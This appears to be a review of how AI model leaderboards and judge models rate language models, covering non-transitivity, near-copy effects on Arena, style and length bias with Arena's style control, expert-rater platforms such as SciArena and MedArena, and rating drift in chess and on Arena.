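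Bertrand and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the spinning-top paper, accept that StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II contain cycles, but observe that transitivity still seems to hold for many players. They think Elo's more general fault is that it assumes additivity. They break a game's table of log-odds into components called disc games, and call the game mainly transitive if the largest component is transitive, even though the smaller ones are cyclic. Ratings based on this method predicted the win rates in tables from real games, including chess and StarCraft II, significantly better than Elo did.

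The two papers are compatible, because a game can contain vast numbers of cyclic strategies while most differences among its actual players are transitive. Tang and colleagues object that complete tables of win rates are very different from ordinary match records, in which most pairs are missing. The single rating predicted better on raw StarCraft records, as the table above shows, so additivity can be the most useful assumption when data are scarce, even if it is plainly false.

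### Near-copies on Arena

Arena has enough votes to show where additivity fails. Bakshi and colleagues tested the prediction that voters separate near-copies more sharply than their scores imply. They used 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, other models from one lab, or unrelated. They then fitted one score per model and one multiplier, k, for each kind of related pair:

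log-odds of A beating B = k × (A's score − B's score)

For unrelated pairs, k is 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. The main analysis excluded ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, leaving 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs.

| Relationship | Pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval | Ties counted as half-wins | Newer votes, 2025 |
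|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes from one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The more closely two models are related, the more lopsided their votes are compared with what their scores imply. For the two sizes of Llama 3, the direct win rate was 64.7%, while their scores implied 60.3%. This gap is well measured, since chance would typically move the direct figure by only about half a point. Ordinary scores implied that the preview version of Yi-Large had a 55% chance of beating Yi-Large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

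A simpler check gives a similar result. For each pair, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. Under additivity, the two should match, giving a slope of 1. The slopes were 1.28, 1.23 and 1.10 for the three kinds of related pair, and 0.99 for unrelated pairs. On average, additivity holds almost exactly between models from different labs, but individual pairs still deviate from it. In the 2024 data, results scattered around the fitted win rates with about 1.7 times the variance expected by chance.

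The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. Voters call a tie 44% of the time between versions of the same model and 43% between sizes, against 35% between unrelated models. Near-copies therefore tend either to tie or to have one clearly beat the other. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half-wins, as Arena has traditionally done, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.19, so the headline figure overstates the effect on a published Arena score.

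The pattern doesn't seem to come from Arena's heavy sampling of new models after launch, often against their predecessors. Giving each model a separate score for every week hardly changed the multipliers, and leaving out each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

The replication used 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 on 53 newer models. All three multipliers were again above 1, and together they differed from the Bradley-Terry prediction with a p-value of 0.004. There were too few votes for any single multiplier to be convincing, or to tell whether the effect has shrunk. Pooling the two datasets gives multipliers of 1.35, 1.25 and 1.12.

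The two datasets differ in how much the text of the answers explains. In the 2025 votes, similar wording predicted lopsided results so well that knowing the models' family relationship added almost nothing. In the 2024 votes, similar formatting was the best predictor, and knowing the family relationship still helped. In both, surface similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in meaning.

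### What a correction changes

Bakshi and colleagues then added the multipliers, along with matching terms for ties, to the rating model. This barely changed the leaderboard on the 2024 data. Scores shifted by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so the unusual results between related models have little effect on any model's score. On the 2025 data, a version of the correction based on similarity between answers moved some models by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers were unlike other models' answers.

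The correction matters more for checking whether a new version beats the old one. Ordinary scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even on votes held back from the fit, and the multipliers roughly halved that error. Most of the overall gain in prediction came from handling ties better. When the team fixed the multipliers on 2024 data and applied them to the 2025 models, the gain in predicting winners was too small to distinguish from zero.

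A developer can avoid the problem by collecting votes that compare the two related models directly. In simulations, about 260 of these votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates based on votes against other opponents had an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many votes there were, because more data can't remove a bias in the formula.

The team also used judge models to test Luce's axiom. Four judges chose among two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts. In a choice between A and an unrelated answer, adding a near-copy of A took votes mostly from A, as in Debreu's example of the two recordings. The shift in log-odds averaged 0.10, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.16. But when the team compared choices only within the same prompt, the shift fell to 0.03 and was no longer clearly different from zero. Much of the apparent violation may come from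 pooling prompts on which A and its near-copy both do well with prompts on which both do badly.

### Judge models and the choice of baseline

Many automatic benchmarks never compare the ranked models with each other. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a judge model prefers their answers to those of one baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, on a set of 805 instructions. If strong transitivity held, any baseline would give the same order, apart from ties and chance.

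Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran every pairing among 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and ranked the models using each one in turn as the baseline. Only four kept the same rank throughout. On average, any two of the rankings agreed on 61% of positions. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo split their direct comparisons evenly, but their order depended on the baseline. GPT-4o led by 68% to 67% with Llama 3 70B as the baseline, and GPT-4-Turbo led by 72% to 68% with Claude 3 Opus.

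Some of this instability is noise. On 805 instructions, a one-point lead like the one against Llama is well within chance, and closely matched models would trade places even if the judge were perfectly consistent. The four-point gap against Claude is more suggestive, since additivity implies that two models that tie with each other should do equally well against a third.

A round-robin, in which every model is compared with every other, avoids dependence on one baseline. Xu and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to all the comparisons and checked the resulting ranking against Arena's. Switching from one baseline to a round-robin raised the rank correlation from 81.4% to 85.4% without an adjustment for answer length, and from 95.0% to 96.4% with one. The length adjustment therefore improved the judge's agreement with human voters far more than the round-robin did. A round-robin is also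 expensive, since each new model must be compared with all the others. Xu and colleagues found that a tournament that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength gives nearly the same ranking, with a number of pairings that grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

### Cycles over single questions

Judges are less consistent on single questions. Xu and colleagues took three models at a time and checked whether GPT-4-Turbo's three verdicts on each instruction were consistent with one another. The verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions, whichever models it compared.

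Most of these failures involve ties rather than cycles. The team had the judge read each pair in both orders, averaged its preferences, and called anything between 47.5% and 52.5% a tie. Its count of failures therefore includes cases where A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, which can happen whenever small differences add up. Without the tie rule, the failure rate was between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and at most 2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose largely by position, so its averaged preferences were often close enough to 50% to count as ties.

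The order of the answers also explains some of the inconsistency. The more a judge's preference changed when the answers swapped places, the more often its verdicts conflicted. Averaging over both orders cut GPT-4-Turbo's conflicts by 17% to 44% compared with showing the answers in a random order. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased conflicts.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports higher rates for questions that need long answers. When judges compared three answers to one question, GPT-4o produced strict cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. The test covered only cases where the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so a judge that chose at random would complete a cycle half the time. All three judges were much more consistent than that. Consistency is a poor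 guide to accuracy, though, because they all agreed with human preferences 68% to 69% of the time despite their different cycle rates. Stronger and newer judges than these may well form fewer cycles, as GPT-4-Turbo did in most of the comparisons with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Noise or mixed criteria

A judge's preferences might form a cycle because its verdicts on close pairs are partly random. The judge might also weigh different qualities in different comparisons, preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for detail. More samples would remove a cycle caused by randomness but confirm one caused by changing criteria.

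Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to tell these apart. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair within each of four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, US city populations and isotope half-lives. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings of the question, with repeated samples. In nearly every case, the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity by more than random error around a single ranking would produce. The departures remained significant for every model and task when the team held the wording and order fixed.

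One example comes from GPT-OSS 20B, which had to choose whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Together, these rankings can produce cyclic preferences, as different voters' rankings do in the Condorcet paradox. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, plus some random choices, and tested it on pairs left out of the fit. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

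The separate rankings don't always represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. No measure of population could justify both positions, so this looks like a persistent confusion about one city. Not all models need a mixture. A single ranking fitted Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, but not on jokes.

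This is good evidence that random error around one ranking isn't the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence for the mixture itself, because Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between related items could produce similar patterns, and they have no independent check that the inferred rankings exist. The items were cities, jokes and people, so the study didn't test whether the same thing happens when a judge compares chatbot answers, though it plausibly does.

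Mixed criteria can certainly produce cycles among AI models when the criteria are explicit. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated each measure in a benchmark as one voter. On a set of formal logic questions, the three voters ranked three models as follows:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
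| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

When models are compared on accuracy, speed and brevity, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle like this in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. That figure is less striking than it sounds, because they searched many combinations of models and measures and needed only one cycle per subject. Giving speed and brevity the same weight as accuracy also makes cycles much more likely. Arena voters may care about all three, but they don't divide into equal groups that each judge by one.

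### Do language models beat each other in circles?

A cycle in a judge's verdicts on one question can disappear when the verdicts are averaged over many questions. Xu and colleagues checked all 1,140 groups of three among their 20 models and found no cycles when the judge read each pair in both orders. They found a few when it read each pair once in a random order. The conflicts on single questions were too few, and too varied in direction, to reverse the overall results.

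The evidence from human votes is less direct but is consistent with this. Bakshi and colleagues tested a rating model that gives each language model four numbers and can represent cycles. It reduced log loss on held-out votes by at most 0.0002, from about 1.05, and did worse than ordinary scores on pairs missing from the fit. Tang and colleagues also found no gain on Arena from a model with eight numbers.

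Such tests would probably have detected strong cycles if they were common. About 100 decisive votes per pair are enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from an even contest. Detecting a cycle in which each model beats the next only 52% of the time takes about 2,400 decisive votes for each of the three pairs. The pairs that Bakshi and colleagues analysed in the 2024 data averaged about 430. Arena's leaderboard of November 2026 had about 100 votes per possible pair, including ties, because the number of pairs has grown faster than the number of votes. Weak cycles among closely matched models could therefore exist unnoticed.

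## How far do votes reward style instead of quality?

A rating can predict votes accurately and still reward style over quality, because a vote doesn't record why someone preferred an answer. On Arena, longer answers tend to win, and formatting and tone have smaller associations with winning. When Arena's operators adjusted for length and formatting in 2024, one model dropped 12 places. It is less clear how much of this is bias, since some answers are long because they contain more.

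### How an answer can win without better content

A voter who reads quickly, or who can't check the facts, has to rely on how an answer looks and sounds. A long answer looks thorough, headings and bold text make it easy to skim, and a confident tone suggests knowledge. Flattery can make the reader more receptive to the rest. A developer can train a model to do all of this without improving its knowledge of any subject.

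*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Chatbots can learn the same preferences in training, because developers often train them with preference models, which predict which answer a rater would choose. According to *From Lists to Emojis*, these models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and a training set with less than 1% biased examples can create a significant bias.

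### Arena's style control

In August 2024, the operators asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high on Arena and Anthropic's Claude models so low, when many users' experience suggested otherwise. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) answered with an adjustment called style control. It adds four features of each answer to the Bradley-Terry fit: its length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature has a coefficient, written here as c:

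log-odds of A beating B = (A's score − B's score) + c1 × length gap + c2 × list gap + c3 × heading gap + c4 × bold gap

The gaps compare the two answers in one vote. For length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), the calculation is

length gap = (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers makes the gap proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens have a gap of about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a gap of 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalised the gaps so that the coefficients could be compared.

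The regression estimates the scores and coefficients together. Each model's score accounts for its usual performance, so the coefficients depend mainly on how a model's results vary from vote to vote. If models win more often when their answers are longer than usual relative to the opponent's, the length coefficient is positive. Applying that coefficient to the average length differences between models lowers the scores of those that usually write long answers.

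| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit of the normalised length gap is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer wins 56% of votes between two models with equal scores. That is equivalent to about 43 Elo points, enough to reorder a crowded leaderboard. A similar difference in lists adds only about 5 points, but the list coefficient more than triples when the fit leaves out length, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

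The next table shows how the ranks of six models changed. Several models could share a rank if their intervals overlapped.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts: before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
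| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

The top model kept its rank, but two small models that had tied with much larger ones fell well behind them. Length had the largest coefficient, but controlling for formatting moved some models further. Claude 3 Opus, for example, rose two places when the fit controlled only for length and eight when it controlled only for formatting.

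Style control is still part of Arena's method. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients were fairly stable between April and July 2025. The leaderboard history that Arena released in 2026 includes text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The search leaderboard has defaulted to rankings without style control since August 2025, because Arena noticed that style affects votes differently there.

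### Bias or real quality?

Style control measures an association between style and winning, which may not be causal. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of about 70 Elo points, and A's answers are typically one unit longer. Adjusting for length with the published coefficient cuts the lead to about 27 points, for a predicted win rate of 54%.

If A's extra length is padding, the lower figure is a fair estimate of its advantage in content. If A writes more because it includes steps and warnings that users need, the adjustment has removed 43 points that A earned through quality. The votes could be the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which is true.

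LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. It proposed randomised trials of length and formatting. Voters would see the same content in randomly chosen styles, so any difference in their votes would come from the style.

The adjustment can also remove too little of style's effect, because it covers only the features included in the fit. A model keeps the votes it wins through a charming tone, except to the extent that charm correlates with length or formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for loading time, which can influence votes without appearing in the text.

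Using a single coefficient also assumes that style affects votes equally for every kind of request. People may want a long answer when they ask for a detailed report, but not when they ask for a phone number. The exception for the search leaderboard suggests that these differences can be large enough to matter.

### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to tone and emojis. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labeled the tone of the chatbot's replies in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

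Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult.

These win rates don't account for length or for which models wrote the answers. In the full regression, the coefficients were 0.238 for length, 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral tone and −0.004 for emojis. Tone therefore seems to matter much less than length, and there is no sign that emojis alone win votes. Adjusting for tone still changed the rankings. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose.

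Chen and colleagues planned to add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard. No such control appears in Arena's changelog from its start in July 2025 up to October 2026.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The experimental Llama model was already controversial. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of Maverick on Arena differed from the one developers could download. The platform's statement of 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), describes the Arena version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, as "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

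The statement says Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what the platform expected of developers. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public review. It also promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and revise its policies. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public.

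The case shows that a developer thought it worthwhile to tune a model for voters' preferences, and that the rated model can differ from the one people download. The tuning may have improved more than style, since training on preferences can also make answers more useful. The experimental model's fall under the combined style and sentiment control suggests that style explained part of its success. Testing many variants privately can also raise a developer's score, even if none is tuned for style.

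### Scientists as raters

One way to reduce the influence of style is to use raters who know the subject. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a voting platform for questions about scientific literature. Its first raters were 102 researchers, mostly graduate students, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. By January 2026 the platform had 20,832 votes.

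For each question, SciArena gives two models the same 30 relevant passages from scientific papers, and each model writes an answer with citations. Another model then converts the answers to plain text in a standard format, which removes headings, bold text and similar formatting but doesn't equalise length. Because this happens before anyone votes, the ratings don't depend on a statistical estimate of how much formatting affected the votes.

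| Platform | Raters | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Search Arena (answers from web search) | Public | 0.33 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Public | 0.27 |
| Arena | Public | 0.25 |
| SciArena | Researchers | 0.14 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from this comparison that SciArena has less length bias and more reliable votes. The lower length bias is plausible, but the difference could also come from SciArena's design, because both models work from the same sources and write in the same format. The coefficient also can't show whether the researchers who voted were wrong to prefer longer answers.

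The results for citations are better evidence that expertise matters. The researchers who voted on SciArena favoured answers whose citations supported the text (a coefficient of 0.155) and marked down those with irrelevant or contradictory citations (−0.154). On Search Arena, both supporting and irrelevant citations helped, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. However, the SciArena figures depend on how a language model, o4-mini, classified the relevance of citations.

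Zhao and colleagues also examined 200 votes, mainly on engineering questions, to find out why OpenAI's o3 did so well. They credited its fuller explanations of the cited papers, precise terminology, clear structure and broad coverage. Structure is arguably style and the other three are mostly content, though precise terminology can also make an answer sound more expert than it is.

The researchers were fairly consistent. A second expert agreed with the original vote on 82% of 400 pairs, and raters who saw a pair again at least two weeks later repeated their choice 94% of the time. The best judge model, o3, agreed with the researchers less often, matching 65.1% of 2,000 votes, where guessing would match half. That test left out ties and used a different sample, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

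The downloadable Llama 4 Maverick ranked 37th of 38 models on SciArena, 307 points behind o3. This result can't measure how much Meta's tuning affected the experimental version's Arena rating, because SciArena used different questions and raters and didn't include that version.

### Doctors as raters

In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar platform where clinicians asked their own medical questions. The site checked the credentials of US users but could not check those of users in other countries. Between March and November 2025, it collected 1,571 preferences on 12 models from 357 users. Users spent an average of two and a half minutes on each comparison, although half of the comparisons took under a minute.

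Clinicians gave a written reason for 153 of their choices. About a third of the reasons cited depth and detail, a fifth accuracy and clinical validity, and a tenth references or current guidelines. Most of the rest concerned clarity or fitted no category. The reasons varied with the task. Presentation and clarity made up 60% of the reasons for requests about communicating with patients, and depth and detail made up 75% for requests involving clinical documents. The figures for individual tasks are rough because there were so few reasons in total.

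These expert raters still responded to formatting. In a statistical fit like Arena's, the coefficient for bold text was 0.631, far above Arena's 0.019, and the coefficient for lists was −0.399. Both estimates are imprecise, and the interval for bold text runs from 0.30 to 1.01. Bold text and lists also tend to appear together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. Length was not a significant predictor in the full fit, however, and the data don't support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that it contributes little to perceived quality. The length coefficient was 0.118, with an interval from −0.073 to 0.322, which includes both zero and Arena's 0.249. Doctors may be less influenced by length than the public, but 1,571 votes are too few to tell.

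Adjusting for style barely changed the overall ranking, and ratings with and without the adjustment correlated at 0.96. Some models moved more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points but remained near the bottom, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third.

Neither platform compared its votes with an answer key, so agreement among experts doesn't rule out a shared bias toward detailed or well-presented answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may sometimes prefer a persuasive but wrong answer.

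### Irrelevant changes and judge models

Judge models allow a more direct test, because researchers can change the style of an answer and have the model judge it again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual pairwise judging, with ties allowed, with absolute scoring, in which the judge scores each answer from 1 to 7 without seeing the other.

The main experiment used answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The team recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer in a different style but keep its facts and errors, and counted how often the rewritten answer won. The table averages results across four judges, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5.

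| Change to the losing answer | Reversals in pairwise judging | Reversals in absolute scoring |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More complex and academic wording | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More polite and accommodating | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judge models were not reliably more resistant to assertive wording. It reversed 42.5% of pairwise choices by the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 33.3% of those by a much smaller Llama, but only 25.5% of those by the largest Qwen.

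Some of these reversals may have causes other than the named feature. The experiment had no neutral rewrite for comparison, and rewording an answer in any way could reverse a close decision. A capable model might also improve a weak answer's clarity while changing its tone. Since MT-Bench questions are open-ended, a more polite answer might really be better.

A second experiment avoids most of these problems. The judges assessed only whether answers followed formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs, which a program could check. One answer followed every instruction, and the other broke some but sounded more assertive. Pairwise judges became much worse at choosing the compliant answer, especially when the other broke only one or two of three instructions. The accuracy of absolute scoring hardly changed.

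Absolute scoring is stable partly because it is less sensitive than pairwise judging, which detects smaller differences, including irrelevant ones. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, absolute scoring gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases. The identical scores were correct here, but a scale that gives most good answers the same score would also make it hard to separate the best models.

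This weakness can affect a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-rated models more assertive and recalculated the Elo ratings. The models rose considerably when the ratings were based on pairwise choices, but much less when the ratings were based on absolute scores. The study didn't test people, so its 35% is not an estimate of how often Arena's voters would change their minds. It also didn't include newer judge models, which may be less affected by style.

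### Is readability part of quality?

There is a good case for counting some style as quality, because a correct explanation is of little use to readers who can't follow it. When a doctor asks for a simple account of a disease to give to a patient, clear presentation is most of the task. LMArena argues that human preference is a critical part of evaluating systems designed for people, and aims to separate it into components such as tone, helpfulness and formatting.

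On this view, the ordinary rating estimates which model's answers people prefer as written, while the style-controlled rating estimates which they would prefer if length and formatting were equal, provided that the regression has measured the effects of both correctly. The ordinary rating suits someone who will use a chatbot with its default style. A developer who will specify the format anyway will find the style-controlled rating more useful, since it is easier to make a model write briefly than to give it knowledge it lacks.

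Neither rating measures correctness. Removing the advantage of length does not penalise a short, confident falsehood that voters believe. One possible remedy is to rate accuracy separately from other qualities. *Style Over Substance* reports that this significantly improved judge models' evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to crowdsourced human raters' evaluations.

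## Do ratings stay comparable when raters, prompts and competitors change?

A rating of 1400 in one year may not mean the same as 1400 in another, because votes determine only the gaps between ratings. To compare ratings over time, a leaderboard needs either an anchor (a competitor whose rating is held fixed) or enough competitors that took part in both periods. Both methods assume that these competitors haven't changed and that raters still judge them by the same standard on the same kinds of prompts. Unlike chess, where the players change under fixed rules, AI leaderboards have many models that stay the same while the prompts and raters change.

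### Inflation and deflation in chess

Games between players with the same K only move points from one to the other, so the total in the pool changes mainly when players enter or leave. Suppose a junior enters at 1200, improves to 1800 and then quits. The 600 points came from opponents, whose ratings are now lower although they play as well as before. This is called deflation, and it means a given rating now takes more skill to hold. Inflation is the reverse, and can occur when players enter with ratings that are too high, lose points to others and quit.

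Federations also change the scale directly. ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (2026) notes that FIDE gave 100 points to almost all women in 1987. Starting in 1993, FIDE also lowered the rating men needed to enter its list, in steps, from 2205 to 1000. The average rating dropped sharply because the list was admitting weaker players, so the drop isn't evidence of deflation.

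*Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) compares five years of chess results with Elo's predictions. Sonas advises FIDE, the international chess federation, and did the analysis for it. Players rated 200 points above their opponents scored 68%, while Elo predicted 76%. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against opponents rated near 1400, while Elo predicted 8%. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were about 60% as large as the ratings implied.

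Sonas traces the problem mostly to newcomers. From 2010 to 2013, some entered with ratings that were too low and others too high, and the errors roughly cancelled out. Later, the most common starting ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and players who started there immediately took points from established opponents. Those opponents, now underrated, took points from the next people they played. Ratings fell first at the bottom of the list and last at the top, which widened the spread. Every January from 2010, between 20,000 and 21,000 players had ratings of 2200 or more, even though the list was growing quickly.

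A reply to Sonas's proposal, *should these quantities be linear* (2023), argues that some of the favourites' shortfall is unavoidable because ratings are uncertain. A player with a high rating has, on average, been a little lucky, so the true gap between two players tends to be smaller than the gap between their ratings.

On 1 March 2024 FIDE raised every standard rating below 2000 by

0.40 × (2000 − rating)

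FIDE raised players rated 1000 to 1400 and players rated 1400 to 1640, without their playing a game. It also raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400 and began adding two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to each newcomer's first results, to bring starting ratings closer to the middle. It also restored an older rule that treats any rating gap above 400 points as 400. In 2025 FIDE dropped that rule again for players rated 2650 or more, as *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports.

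In Sonas's simulations, the correction removed about two-thirds of the favourites' shortfall. *FIDE rating changes* (vladchess, 2024), an independent analysis, found mild deflation seven months after the correction. Newcomers entered at an average of 1571, slightly below the 1599 that the formula would have produced from the previous year's average. Compared with an independent rating system, FIDE's ratings were also too low for players from Sri Lanka, India and several other countries. These countries have many young players, and their players seldom compete abroad. A follow-up, *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025), reported that ratings above 2000 were still deflating. A one-time correction therefore doesn't keep a scale stable if the cause of the drift remains.

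### When the share of coding prompts rises

A language model with fixed weights can anchor a rating scale in a way that no chess player can. LMArena (2025) sets one such model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, to 1114 each time it calculates the scores. This stops the whole scale from sliding up or down, but the prompts can still change.

Suppose an anchor has a rating of 1300, and models A and B each compete only against it. A is much better than the anchor at coding and slightly better at everything else, while B is fairly good at both.

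| Model | Wins on coding prompts | Wins on other prompts | Rating with 20% coding | Rating with 50% coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% | 1370 | 1427 |
| B | 60% | 65% | 1400 | 1389 |
| Anchor | – | – | 1300 | 1300 |

When 20% of the prompts are about coding, A wins 60% of its contests and B wins 64%. When 50% are, A wins 67.5% and B wins 62.5%. A overtakes B once coding makes up more than a third of the prompts, even though neither model has changed.

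The choice of anchor also affects how the change looks. If the leaderboard had fixed A at 1370 instead, B would have dropped from 1400 to 1332 and the old anchor from 1300 to 1243. The gaps between models in each period would be the same, but B would seem to have lost 68 points instead of 11. With an old anchor that is weak at coding, almost every other model's score rises instead as coding prompts become more common.

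### What people ask on Arena

Arena's mix of prompts has changed about as much as in the example. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. The topics are also unusual. A sample of 33,000 early conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

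LMArena found substantial increases in coding and hard prompts between April and July 2025. Such changes matter because a model's rank can differ by category, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did in the 2024 rankings. However, category shares are uncertain. For example, the share of prompts labeled as testing instruction following fell in 2025, but LMArena attributes most of that fall to a new classifier that applied the label more strictly.

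Changes to the website can have a similar effect. The interface that Arena launched in May 2025 lets people continue a conversation after voting. The site then picks two new models and gives them the winning answer as context. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's data came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models did better in later rounds if the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model, so their scores depended partly on which model had written it.

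In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats, which changed the mix of prompts again. Arena reports that the prompts in these chats are longer and harder, and that more of them involve coding and instruction following. It uses only the chats in which the person chose a winner, so the new votes include no ties. If ties count as half-wins, adding these votes widens the gaps between ratings, even if people's preferences are the same.

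### Who votes

A platform can change who votes by changing its rules. Arena's video leaderboards once included votes from Discord users who hadn't written the prompt. Since the platform moved video voting to its own website, only the author of a prompt can vote.

A change of raters affects ratings more when groups of people disagree more. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, who work for the research-recruitment company Prolific, used it to recruit 23,404 people in the US and UK for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). Participants compared 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth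 in the same age groups.

If a platform's users became older on average, Magistral would therefore probably fall in the rankings even if the model itself didn't change. Some of the average shift may be noise, because many lower-ranked models in the study were too close to separate, and small differences can move such models several places.

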